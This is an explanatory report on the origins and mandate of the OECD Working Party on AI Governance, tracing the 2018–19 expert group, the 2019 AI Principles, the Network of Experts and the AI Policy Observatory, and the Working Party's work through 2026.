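# The OECD Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO): origins, establishment and mandate

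## How the OECD makes policy, and how it came to work on AI (to May 2018)

The Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance is a body of government delegates that steers AI policy work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries. It belongs to the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, which created it in 2022. Its main task is to help governments carry out the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), according to the Recommendation's background notes. The Recommendation is a non-binding standard better known as the AI Principles.

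The Working Party shares the acronym AIGO with an earlier, informal body, the "AI Group of experts at the OECD", which met between September 2018 and February 2019 and prepared the proposal behind the AI Principles. To avoid confusion, this report calls the informal group "the 2018–19 expert group" and the 2022 body "the Working Party". In a timeline on its AI website, the OECD describes the 2022 body as the "first official" working party on the subject. "Official" has a fairly precise meaning at the OECD, which depends on how the organisation is structured.

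### The Council, the committees and the groups around them

The Council is the OECD's highest decision-making body. The Secretary-General chairs its meetings, which bring together ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, and once a year it meets at ministerial level. Most of the detailed work happens in more than 300 committees, expert groups and working groups, whose meetings draw around 40,000 people a year. The Secretariat, a permanent staff of about 3,300, drafts the papers, collects the data and organises the meetings.

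The legal basis for this structure is Article 9 of the OECD's founding Convention of 1960, which allows the Council to set up whatever subsidiary bodies the organisation needs. Those bodies, usually committees, set up working parties and other groups. The OECD's online register lists the formal bodies, with the chairs, creation date, mandate and duration of each where available. The printed edition, OECD (2010), shows rank by framing the titles of principal bodies, underlining those of working parties and italicising those of groups one level further down.

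A committee can create a subsidiary body by agreeing to do so at a meeting. In April 2009, for example, the Education Policy Committee agreed to establish a group of national experts on evaluation and assessment, put it in charge of one project on school outcomes, and gave it a mandate until the end of 2010. Such fixed terms are common, so many bodies need periodic renewal. The 2010 directory also warned that some bodies had existed for so long that the text of their mandates no longer fully described their work.

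Committees also call on informal expert groups. The OECD set out the limits of such groups in its terms of reference for the Network of Experts on AI, an advisory network that first met in 2020. Its expert groups are not official bodies and are not subject to the rules for such bodies. They cannot take official decisions or issue guidance on the OECD's behalf. Participants are unpaid volunteers who serve renewable one-year terms and do not represent the organisation.

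Because its delegates speak for governments, a formal body can approve a report as the product of an OECD committee. It can also declassify the report, lifting the usual restriction on OECD drafts so that the public can read it. A committee can also approve a draft legal text and propose it to the Council. Even if outside experts wrote much of a document, it has no official standing until a formal body agrees to it. A working party comes under a parent committee, which may also need to approve its texts.

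The OECD normally adopts a text by consensus, which means that no member objects. Each government therefore has something close to a veto, and drafters look for wording that all of them can accept. The Network of Experts can use a looser rule because it is advisory and its agreements do not commit governments. Its co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning that nobody speaks against a proposal, but they can accept "rough consensus", which requires only half the participants plus one. If that fails, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided that it describes the disagreement neutrally.

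### Decisions and Recommendations

The Council can adopt two main kinds of legal act. A Decision is legally binding on every member except those that abstain when the Council adopts it. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD defines it as a political commitment to the principles in the text, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement them". An adherent is a country that has formally signed up, whether or not it is an OECD member. The AI Principles are a Recommendation.

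The OECD usually sets standards this way. In an annual update on its standard-setting, it counted around 500 legal instruments since its creation, about 270 of them in force, and the vast majority were not binding.

The case for the OECD's non-binding standards rests more on a few prominent examples than on measured effects. By the organisation's own account, in a note by the Secretary-General to the Council, its standards provided the basis for privacy laws across its member countries, and its AI Recommendation served as the basis for AI principles that the G20 group of large economies adopted (OECD, 2024). The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), which covered the years 2009 to 2020, found from quantitative data that the Committee's products had only a moderate direct impact on policy, although interviews with policymakers gave a more positive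 picture.

### The Committee and those who sit with it

A Council resolution of 1 April 1982 established the committee behind the OECD's AI work as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. By 2010 it had four working parties, on communication infrastructure, the information economy, information security and privacy, and indicators for the information society. In 2014 it became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP).

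The Committee had a broad mandate, last revised in 2018 at the time of the evaluation. It was to develop evidence-based policy for an open, inclusive and trusted digital economy, and to help governments respond to digitalisation across all their ministries instead of treating it as a matter for the telecommunications sector. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who became the Committee's chair, said in a collection of interviews with OECD committee chairs that part of the Committee's mission was to understand how specific technologies, including AI and 5G, affect society and the economy.

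The Committee took its latest name, the Digital Policy Committee, probably in early 2024. The terms of reference for the Network of Experts, posted in July 2024, date the change to that year (OECD, 2024), and the Secretary-General's note confirms that the new name was in use by the Committee's meeting of 3–4 April. The new name also heads the OECD's *Participation Plan* (2023), a list of the non-members that may attend, whose most recent dated entry is from May 2023, but the Secretariat may have changed the heading later without adding an entry. OECD documents now often use the new name for events that took place under the old one, including the decisions of 2018.

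The Committee normally meets twice a year, in the same week as its working parties. The participation plan listed five of these, including the Working Party on AI Governance, and the OECD still listed five subsidiary bodies in January 2026. The evaluation rated the Committee's functioning "highly satisfactory" but found that fewer delegates were coming from national capitals. This was its first point for improvement, and it is a weakness because the Committee's authority comes from the governments that take part.

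Some governments outside the OECD take part too. Under the 2023 plan, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand were Participants, with access to the Committee and all its working parties. Russia had held the same status until the Council suspended it in March 2022. The Council had invited China to become a Participant in 2006, but China had still not answered by 2023, so it could attend only those meetings or agenda items to which the Committee invited it.

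Four stakeholder groups sit with the government delegates:

- Business at OECD (BIAC), for companies and employers;
- the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), for organised labour;
- the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), for civil society organisations;
- the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), for the engineers and organisations that develop and run the internet.

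Business and labour already had a formal role in the Committee's work when CSISAC and ITAC joined them in 2008. According to the OECD, their addition made the Committee one of the first bodies in any international organisation to engage formally with civil society and the technical community on digital policy.

The groups take part in the work as well as observing it, but the member governments make the decisions. CSISAC's *OECD Meetings* (2016) records that civil society experts analysed draft OECD papers and suggested changes before the Committee's November 2016 session. CSISAC then sent Marc Rotenberg to the working party on security and privacy, Claire Milne to the one on communications, and Suso Baleato to the Committee itself. BIAC, TUAC and CSISAC all told the evaluators they were satisfied with their part in the work. The evaluators still advised the Committee to review periodically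 which civil society organisations took part and why, and to balance the interests they represented.

### From Takamatsu to the decision of May 2018

Japan pushed early for international principles on AI. In April 2016 the ministers responsible for information and communications technology in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Takamatsu, Japan. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the website of the International Social Security Association, Japan's government argued at the meeting that AI networks, with their benefits and risks, needed safeguards and a set of high-level principles. Iida, who later chaired the Committee, led the G7 working group for that meeting and has described the OECD as the main "knowledge partner" of the G7 and G20 on digital policy.

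Takamatsu was not an OECD event, and the account in the background notes to the AI Recommendation starts some months later. OECD staff have nevertheless counted Takamatsu as part of the organisation's own history. AISIS's *Outcomes of the Policy Session* (2019), a set of slides from a conference in Mexico City that gives an OECD official as the contact, lists it first among the OECD's work on AI.

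The Committee itself took up AI in November 2016, at the Technology Foresight Forum it held roughly every two years to acquaint policymakers with a new technology. Earlier forums had covered cloud computing, green growth, big data and the internet of things. Member countries chose AI for 2016, with strong support from Japan's communications ministry, according to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016). The organisers justified the choice by pointing to how fast AI was spreading through the economy. They also noted that a program had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go that year, about a decade before experts had expected it.

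The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) describes a half-day event on the economic and social implications of AI, held on 17 November at the OECD's conference centre in Paris. Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University in Tokyo, spoke at the forum and reported on it a month later to an expert council of the Japanese communications ministry. His report, 平野 (2016), *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*, describes people standing for lack of seats, although the forum apparently usually had empty chairs.

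Eleven months later, on 26–27 October 2017, the OECD held a conference in Paris called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". Speakers covered the state of research, particularly in machine learning, and uses ranging from scientific discovery and satellite data analysis to composing music. The OECD's published summary, which has the same title, reports "broad agreement" that the pace of development called for national and international policy frameworks, and that all stakeholders should have a part in them. It lists transparency and oversight, algorithmic discrimination and abuses of privacy as the participants' main concerns, along with open questions about liability, security and safety. The summary was a non-binding record of what speakers said, and no government had negotiated it.

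*OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides by two OECD officials for a network of parliamentarians, summarised the two events as finding that AI was changing economic and social sectors more deeply and faster than expected, and that governments ought to speed up as well. Meanwhile, the OECD was surveying the technology, its economic and social effects, and the AI initiatives that governments and others had already started.

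In May 2018 the Committee agreed to form an expert group to "scope" principles that would foster both trust in AI and its adoption. The group was to work out what the principles should cover, with a view to a draft Recommendation in 2019. The OECD later said that the events and the analysis had shown the need for a stable international policy environment. Pairing trust with adoption fits the Committee's economic brief, since its members wanted people to use AI and saw public distrust as an obstacle to that as well as a sign of real risks.

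The Committee made the group informal and opened it to all the stakeholder groups, so engineers, companies, unions and campaigners could take part on the same footing as officials. The Committee kept the power to approve any text the group produced. A Recommendation was not yet certain. In October 2018, five months after the decision, Perset and Nishigata still put a question mark after the words "OECD Council Recommendation on AI".

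## The expert group that prepared the AI Principles (2018–2019)

The Committee agreed in May 2018 to form the expert group, which first met that September and finished its work in February 2019. Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired the group. Min also chaired the Committee, where governments would decide what to do with the group's proposal.

### Who sat in the group

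Perset and Nishigata wrote in their October 2018 slides that national delegations nominated some members of the expert group and the Secretariat invited others. Stakeholder groups also made nominations, according to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the unions' report on the first meeting.

The OECD published a list of 55 participants. The table below sorts them by employer. A few could go in more than one row. Michel Morvan, for example, had posts at a French research institute and a company, and appears under companies.

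| Employer | Named by a government or the European Commission | Named by a stakeholder group | Invited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 27 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Universities and research institutes | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Companies and private laboratories | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Civil society organisations | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Technical community | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
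| UNESCO | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 9 | 13 | 55 |

Officials thus made up about half the group. Some governments sent academics instead. Japan's two members were Susumu Hirano, who had reported on the 2016 forum, and Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. CSISAC chose Marc Rotenberg and Suso Baleato, who had both represented it at OECD meetings in 2016. The invited experts included Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and researchers from Harvard, MIT and the French institute Inria.

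BIAC's four nominees apparently all came from large American technology companies. The list gives employers for two of them, IBM and Microsoft, and only job titles for the other two. But the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) reported after a Committee meeting in July 2019 that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had taken part.

Of the 23 countries that named members to the group, 20 belonged to the OECD, and the other three were Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen of the OECD's 36 members at the time had no nominee. Mexico was the only Latin American country with one, and no African country had any. Having no nominee mattered less for OECD members because they would all have a say when the text reached the Committee, while governments outside the OECD had no such guarantee.

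### Four meetings, from Paris to Dubai

The group first met in Paris on 24–25 September 2018. TUAC reported that members were to contribute to the scope and content of principles on three levels: democratic and social values, operating requirements for AI systems, and guidelines for public policy. By October, according to slides by Perset and Nishigata, the operating requirements included explaining how a system works, which factors influence a result and how certain that result is, as well as detecting bias and being able to challenge results.

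A second meeting followed in Paris in November. Some members presented their own governments' drafts at the meetings. Hirano and Sudoh presented proposals from Japan's Cabinet Office and communications ministry at one of the Paris meetings, according to Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting of the AI expert* (2019). The university also reported that they shared the ministry's draft guidelines for AI research and development and its draft principles for using AI at the third meeting.

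The third meeting was held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge in January 2019. *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate*, a notice from the World Privacy Forum, whose leader Pam Dixon was an invited expert, gives the dates as 15–17 January. These dates probably include the MIT AI Policy Congress, a public conference held on the 15th. The computer scientist Hal Abelson gave the experts a half-day of training in machine learning, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The First MIT AI Policy Congress*. The OECD had no working party for AI at the time, and the World Privacy Forum described the group as part of the Committee's working party on security and privacy, although the Committee itself had agreed to form it.

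The last meeting was in Dubai in February, at the World Government Summit, an annual conference. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting*, an advance notice, gives the dates as 7–9 February. 人間中心のAI社会原則会議's *国内外の動向* (2019), a briefing that the secretariat of a Japanese government council wrote three weeks after the meeting, gives 8–9 February and is probably the better source. According to the briefing, the experts had settled on two sets of proposals by the end of the meeting, one of principles for the "responsible stewardship" of trustworthy AI and the other on national policies and international co-operation.

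### What the experts meant by an AI system

Two subgroups worked on the concepts behind the principles. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, moderated the "What is AI" subgroup. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of Inria moderated the subgroup on the AI system lifecycle, the stages a system passes through from design to use. Eight people from outside the expert group helped the subgroups, including the chair of the international committee on technical standards for AI. The results form the core of the expert group's paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, which the OECD published after the Council had adopted the Recommendation.

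From the start, the OECD chose to define an "AI system" rather than AI itself. The OECD (2024) later explained that a system is a more tangible subject for policy, while what counts as AI keeps changing. For example, many people once considered software that reads printed text to be AI, but most no longer do, even though it still uses textbook AI methods.

The executive summary of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a report published in June 2019, sets out the group's account. An AI system is a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. It does so in three steps:

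1. It perceives its environment through inputs from machines, people or both.
2. It turns those perceptions into a model, either automatically, as in machine learning, or with people building the model by hand.
3. It uses the model to work out options for information or action.

The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* uses a credit-scoring system as a simple example. Borrowers' data are the machine-based input, and rules written by people are the human-based input. The system produces a score, which is a recommendation, and the objective is to approve or deny a loan. In the group's terms, the model is whatever links the data and rules to the score. People as well as machines can supply the input or act on the output, so a loan officer can still make the final decision. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, fits the same description with a different mix of inputs. People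 gave it the rules, and it learned the rest by playing against itself.

The group divided the lifecycle into four phases. The first covers planning and design, collecting and processing data, and building and interpreting the model. The second, verification and validation, checks whether the system works as intended. The third is deployment, and the fourth is operation and monitoring.

This framework also helped determine whom the principles would address. The Recommendation defines "AI actors" as those who play an active role in the lifecycle, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. It uses the wider term "stakeholders" for everyone involved in AI or affected by it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system and uses it on customers is therefore an AI actor even if it wrote none of the code, and its customers are stakeholders.

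### From the experts' proposal to the Council's text

The experts held their last session in Dubai. According to the Japanese briefing, the Secretariat was then to turn their results into a draft Recommendation, which the Committee was to debate at an extra meeting in March. The Committee also consulted other OECD bodies. On 14–15 March 2019, about five weeks after the Dubai session, it approved a final draft and agreed to send it to the Council.

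The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, at its annual meeting of ministers in Paris. All 36 members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which carries the OECD's announcement. None of the six had named anyone to the expert group, and the three non-members that had, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were not among the first 42 countries.

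The OECD has described the experts' influence in slightly different ways. The abstract of the scoping paper says their work "informed" the draft Recommendation, while the OECD's *Overview and agenda* (2020), written for the first meeting of the Network of Experts, describes their proposal as the basis for the Principles. The second, stronger description seems fair with regard to structure, since the two sets of proposals from Dubai correspond to the two sections of the adopted text. The policy chapter of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) also credits the group's work for a list of priorities for human-centred AI, which begins with inclusiveness, as the Principles do.

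The clearest difference is in the definition. The Recommendation kept the group's wording about human-defined objectives, outputs and "varying levels of autonomy", but left out the three steps from input to model to action. The cut probably came after the Dubai meeting, while the Secretariat was drafting or governments were negotiating. It made the definition shorter and less tied to particular techniques, but the definition no longer described how an AI system arrives at its output. Governments put input and inference back when they revised the definition in 2023.

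The text also changed in smaller ways. The description of the lifecycle's first phase no longer mentioned interpreting the model. The text kept the October slides' ideas about the factors behind a result and the ability to challenge it, but dropped the one about the system's level of certainty. The discussion of bias moved to a passage on managing risk.

Other parts of the text needed the Council's authority. In them, the Council instructed the Committee to develop practical guidance, provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy, monitor how adherents carried out the Recommendation, and report back after five years.

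### What the Principles ask for

The first section of the 2019 text contains five principles, addressed to adherents and to all AI actors:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** Stakeholders should seek benefits for people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
- **Human-centred values and fairness.** At every stage of the lifecycle, AI actors should uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. They should also put safeguards in place, such as "capacity for human determination".
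- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. Those it affects should be able to understand the outcome, and those it harms should be able to challenge it.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks in every phase of the lifecycle.
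- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

The second section is for governments. It recommends that they:

- invest in AI research and in open datasets, and encourage private investment in both;
- foster the infrastructure and data-sharing arrangements that AI depends on;
- adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition, and consider letting developers test systems in controlled conditions;
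- give people the skills to use AI and ensure a fair transition for workers;
- co-operate internationally, including by sharing knowledge about AI.

Four of the five principles make AI actors' obligations depend on the context and the "state of art", and several also refer to the actor's role. These qualifications let the same text apply to a small firm using a chatbot and to a laboratory training a new model. They also make it hard to show that anyone has failed to comply with the Recommendation, which is not binding in any case.

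On 8–9 June 2019, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. *報告書２０１９概要* (2019), a report summary by AIネットワーク社会推進会議, an expert panel of Japan's communications ministry, states that the principles quote the OECD Recommendation. G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their summit in Osaka later that month. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which were not among the 42 countries that had adopted the OECD text in May.

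### What business and the unions gained

USCIB, a business lobby group, welcomed the Recommendation. It wrote that its members' experts had "actively shaped" the text and that delegates and stakeholders at the Committee's July 2019 meeting had "uniformly lauded" it. USCIB was describing its own success, but the Recommendation does reflect business concerns. The preamble calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", and it presents trustworthiness as something companies can compete on.

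The result was more mixed for the unions, judging by the priorities TUAC published after the first meeting. TUAC had complained that many policy proposals on the social effects of AI "start and end with education and training". The Recommendation goes further and lists internationally recognised labour rights among the values AI actors should respect. It also asks governments to use social dialogue (talks between employers, unions and often the state) to secure a fair transition, with support for workers whose jobs AI displaces.

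Several of TUAC's firmer demands were weakened or left out. TUAC wanted a requirement that humans remain in command, but the text gives human determination as one example of a safeguard. It also wanted governments to finance transition strategies, but the text does not mention dedicated funding. The principles and the advice on work do not name collective bargaining, and they omit TUAC's call for obligatory validation systems in testing and its rule that nobody should "humanise" robots and AI. A text that 36 governments had to accept by consensus was unlikely to include many such specific duties.

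The Japanese ministry's panel noted more broadly in August 2019 that the Recommendation contained only principles and general explanations of them, leaving concrete measures for the Committee to discuss separately. The OECD said the generality was deliberate because it wanted a standard flexible enough to "stand the test of time" in a fast-moving field. This approach depended on the practical guidance that was supposed to follow. The Committee discussed that guidance on 1–2 July 2019. According to USCIB, the meeting produced no concrete outputs but gave the Secretariat feedback for a revised implementation document, which delegates were due to discuss in November.

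## From an advisory network to a formal working party (2019–2022)

Under the Recommendation of May 2019, the Committee had to write guidance, run a forum and monitor adherents' progress. The original text, in the OECD's database of legal instruments, also required it to develop ways of measuring AI to provide evidence for policy. Its first deadline was to report on progress with the guidance by the end of December 2019.

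According to the OECD's terms of reference for its Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), the Committee agreed in July 2019 to create the Network as a successor to the 2018–19 expert group because that group had been a success. The Committee probably made this decision at its meeting of 1–2 July, although USCIB's report on that meeting does not mention a network.

The Committee was also planning an online AI policy "observatory". Adam Murray, a State Department official who represented the United States at the OECD, said on 25 July 2019 that the organisation meant to open it later that year, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The Secretariat still had to revise the plans for the Committee's November session, and the observatory opened in February 2020.

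In its background notes to the Recommendation, the OECD presents the Network and the Observatory together as its answer to the Council's request for a forum. For the other tasks, the Network's experts worked on guidance, and the Observatory collected the data the Committee needed for measurement and monitoring.

### The first meeting, February 2020

The Network first met at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 26–27 February 2020, with Murray as chair. Murray was a career diplomat who had earlier served at the US delegation to the OECD, according to the OECD's book of members' biographies.

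The OECD (2020) counted representatives from 30 countries and the European Commission, compared with 23 countries in the 2018–19 expert group. The Committee's four stakeholder groups also sent representatives, as did UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The Secretariat invited further experts to fill gaps.

The Committee had three priorities for the experts in 2020:

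- a way to classify AI systems;
- practical guidance on the five principles for AI actors;
- guidance on the five recommendations to governments.

A subgroup took up each one and was to propose a report to the Committee by the end of the year. Publication took longer, and according to the OECD's timeline, a framework for comparing tools for trustworthy AI and a report on national policies both appeared in June 2021, followed by the classification framework in February 2022.

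Participants spent much of the first day comparing existing efforts. The European Commission presented its new white paper on AI, and an official from Singapore presented the country's governance framework and self-assessment guide for organisations. Jack Clark explained OpenAI's approach to its language model GPT-2. There were already so many initiatives that Michael Sellitto of Stanford University called for "a centre of gravity" to organise them, and suggested that the OECD could provide it.

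The second day began with a discussion of how to classify AI systems. The Council had asked for better measurement, and countries cannot compare how much AI they produce or use unless they count the same things. Some speakers proposed technical categories, including ones that an algorithm could derive by clustering data from Microsoft's index of academic research. Others preferred to sort systems by what people use them for. The experts hoped to reach broad agreement on an approach by late 2020.

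### The AI Policy Observatory

The OECD launched the Observatory, a website known as OECD.AI, on 27 February. It brings together the organisation's AI research, data on trends and a database of national AI policies. The OECD developed the database with the European Commission. At the launch, Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister at Japan's communications ministry, said that government policy discussions need comparable material from other countries and that the Observatory could supply it.

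Twice a year, the OECD asks a contact point in each country to report new policies through a structured survey, including each policy's budget and target groups. In its five-year report to the Council, the OECD (2024) called this survey its main tool for tracking national progress. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Because governments supply the information themselves, the entries are good evidence of what they have announced but weaker evidence of what the policies achieved.

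### How the Network works

The Committee must renew the Network's mandate, and did so every year up to 2024. The detailed rules come from the 2024 terms of reference, so practice may have differed somewhat at the start.

Delegates from governments and stakeholder groups nominate experts by writing to the Secretariat, which passes the names to the co-chairs of the relevant expert group, who decide whether to invite them. Each OECD country can nominate up to two members per expert group, and each stakeholder group can appoint two. Countries outside the OECD can nominate members if the co-chairs and the Secretariat invite them to. Others may join as observers with much the same role as members, although members get priority if a meeting room is too small.

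At the end of each one-year term, the co-chairs consider the expert's attendance and whether the group still needs that person's knowledge. The groups usually meet online every six to eight weeks for about 90 minutes.

The Secretariat has considerable influence over the expert groups. It selects the co-chairs after consulting member countries, and can bring in extra experts with the co-chairs' approval. It also drafts the reports, even when the experts reach neither full nor "rough" consensus. Because the groups are only advisory, a formal body still has to approve the reports. Before 2022, the Committee itself approved the main report on national AI policies.

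### The expert group on national AI policies

That report came from the subgroup working on the recommendations to governments. The OECD lists this expert group as running from February 2020, when the Network first met, to March 2022. The group itself first met online on 11 June 2020 to discuss its mandate and scope.

Its co-chairs were Sellitto and András Hlács, a counsellor in Hungary's delegation to the OECD and a vice-chair of the Committee. The membership list has 85 names, excluding the Secretariat. Of these, 49 are listed under 27 countries, 13 under business and two under trade unions. The country members were mostly officials, including Lynne Parker of the White House and Yoichi Iida, the Committee's chair.

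Three OECD officials drafted the group's report, *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), which is based on case studies. Members and guests presented 24 of them over ten online meetings, explaining what their governments or organisations had tried and what had gone wrong. The speakers included a researcher from China's science ministry, although China had not adhered to the Principles. The experts then arranged the lessons by stage of policymaking, from design through implementation to evaluation, with a separate part on international co-operation.

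Canada, Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom were among the first countries with national AI strategies, around 2017. By 2021 the Observatory's database covered more than 60 countries. Some governments had put an existing ministry in charge of their strategy, while others had created a new body. The experts favoured neither arrangement, but they concluded that a strategy works only if someone co-ordinates it across government.

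The case studies also showed how differently governments made policy. Chile drew up its strategy during social unrest and the pandemic. Its officials held 69 regional workshops and 15 webinars, and more than 7,000 people attended the webinars. José Antonio Guridi, one of the officials responsible, told the group that the two crises had led the government to consult more widely than it otherwise would have.

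The report's spending figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and programmes. The United States was spending at least $1 billion a year on non-defence AI research, and Canada's federal and provincial governments had committed C$300 million for 2017–22. Governments were also giving more attention to computing capacity, which researchers and firms need to train and run AI systems.

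The weakest areas were jobs and evaluation. Countries had many programmes for education, retraining and attracting talent, but measures for broader changes in the labour market were "at a very early stage". This partly supported TUAC's 2018 complaint that policy on the social effects of AI was limited to training. Only a few governments had published annual reports on the progress of their strategies.

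Galindo-Romero and colleagues also found that most countries had guidelines for trustworthy AI "largely in line with" the AI Principles. This similarity is only partly due to the Principles' influence. Japan's guidelines are among the examples, and its experts had shared drafts of them with the 2018–19 expert group, so those guidelines also influenced the Principles.

The report is also limited as a test of implementation because officials described their own governments' policies, and several delegations commented on the draft and supplied amendments. It is a useful catalogue of what governments were doing, but it contains little independent evidence on which measures worked.

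The experts finished the report in March 2021. The Committee approved and declassified it on 15 April, and the OECD presented it on 22 June at a webinar organised with the European Commission, according to the OECD's page on the report. In October the OECD held an online discussion on putting the Principles into practice, as part of its annual ministerial meeting.

### The evaluation of the Committee

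In a 2021 evaluation of the Committee, the OECD called its development of the AI Recommendation with stakeholders a good practice that could be of value to other committees. It rated the Committee's relevance "high" and the quality of its products "high to very high". Over the period evaluated, the digital economy rose from a middle-ranking to a high-ranking priority for members.

Attendance by officials from national capitals fell at several of the working parties as well as at the Committee, and the evaluators recommended that the Committee find out why and act on it. They also found that delegates, including members of the Committee's leadership, were struggling to keep track of its many joint projects with other OECD committees.

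None of the evaluation's five recommendations was to create a working party on AI, and the OECD does not mention the evaluation in its published explanations of why it created one. The finding on attendance was still relevant, because a new working party would need officials from capitals to take part.

### One group becomes a working party

In early 2022 the Committee turned the expert group on national AI policies into the Working Party on AI Governance. The terms of reference describe this as "elevating" an informal group into an official OECD body. The OECD's timeline dates the change to March 2022, which is the most precise date in its public accounts. The Committee's decision document does not appear to be public, so the exact day and terms of the decision are unclear.

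Other evidence fits the March date. On 22 March, Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, spoke at a round table on AI regulation. His slides, *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022), listed "1 formal working party, 3 expert groups". A report from JIPDEC (2023), a Japanese institute for the digital economy, confirms that the Working Party grew out of the Network's group on AI policies. The report dates its creation to the Japanese fiscal year that began in April 2022, but Wyckoff's slides show that the Working Party already existed by then.

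The three groups that stayed advisory worked on classification and risk, on tools and accountability, and on computing capacity for AI. They kept their informal status, but the Working Party was now to be the "conduit" through which they fed into the OECD's work programme.

The OECD says the Committee created the new body "in recognition of the growing importance and scope of its work on AI". In 2019 that work consisted mainly of a new Recommendation and plans for carrying it out. By March 2022 the Committee was overseeing the Observatory and had several expert groups producing reports. The OECD also hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative launched in June 2020.

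The OECD has not explained publicly why it chose this group over the others. A likely reason is that the group needed less change to become a body of government delegates than the groups on classification or computing, which relied more on technical expertise. The chosen group dealt with what governments should do, more than half its members were already listed under a country's name, and one of its co-chairs was a vice-chair of the Committee.

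## The Working Party's mandate and how its role has changed (2022–2026)

The account below is based on the summary of the Working Party's mandate on the OECD's AI website, which gives no expiry date. The formal text and the mandate's duration should be in the OECD's online register of bodies.

According to the summary, the Working Party "oversees and gives direction to" the Committee's programme of work on AI policy and governance. The Secretariat and the informal expert groups do most of the research and drafting, while the delegates steer that work and link it to the Committee.

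### The tasks and their products

The Working Party grew out of an expert group on national AI policies, and analysing those policies is still its first task. The main product of this work, *The State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles Four Years On*, came out in October 2023 as a sequel to the 2021 report. In a submission to a United Nations advisory body on AI, the OECD (2024) described this review as "now-annual" and mentioned forthcoming studies of Germany and Egypt.

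The mandate also names two special topics. One is regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. The other is natural language technologies, on which the OECD published a report in April 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

A second task covers impact assessment and accountability. An early product, *Common Guideposts to Promote Interoperability in AI Risk Management*, compared existing frameworks for managing AI risks and found that they followed similar steps. The most practical product so far is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, in which the OECD (2026) advises companies on finding and dealing with harm that they, their suppliers or their customers might cause. It asks a company to:

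1. build responsible conduct into its policies and management;
2. identify actual and potential harms;
3. stop, prevent or reduce them;
4. track the results;
5. communicate what it has done;
6. provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

The guidance applies to suppliers of inputs, companies active in the AI lifecycle and companies that use AI, so investors and chip manufacturers have responsibilities too. An expert group of more than 100 people did the groundwork. The Working Party oversaw the project jointly with the OECD's working party on responsible business conduct, and their two parent committees approved the text on 26 January 2026. The OECD published it on 19 February, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

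The Working Party supervises the AI Policy Observatory's data work. The Observatory's incidents monitor collects media reports of harm from AI and of hazards that could lead to harm. Because it relies on the press, it probably misses many incidents. The OECD's *Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO)*, an entry in its policy database, links the Working Party to proposed definitions of AI incidents and a common format for reporting them. It also links the Working Party to the AI Capability Indicators, a trial scheme from June 2025 for comparing AI with human abilities. An index comparing countries' progress on trustworthy AI has taken longer, and the OECD planned to publish the interactive version in late 2026.

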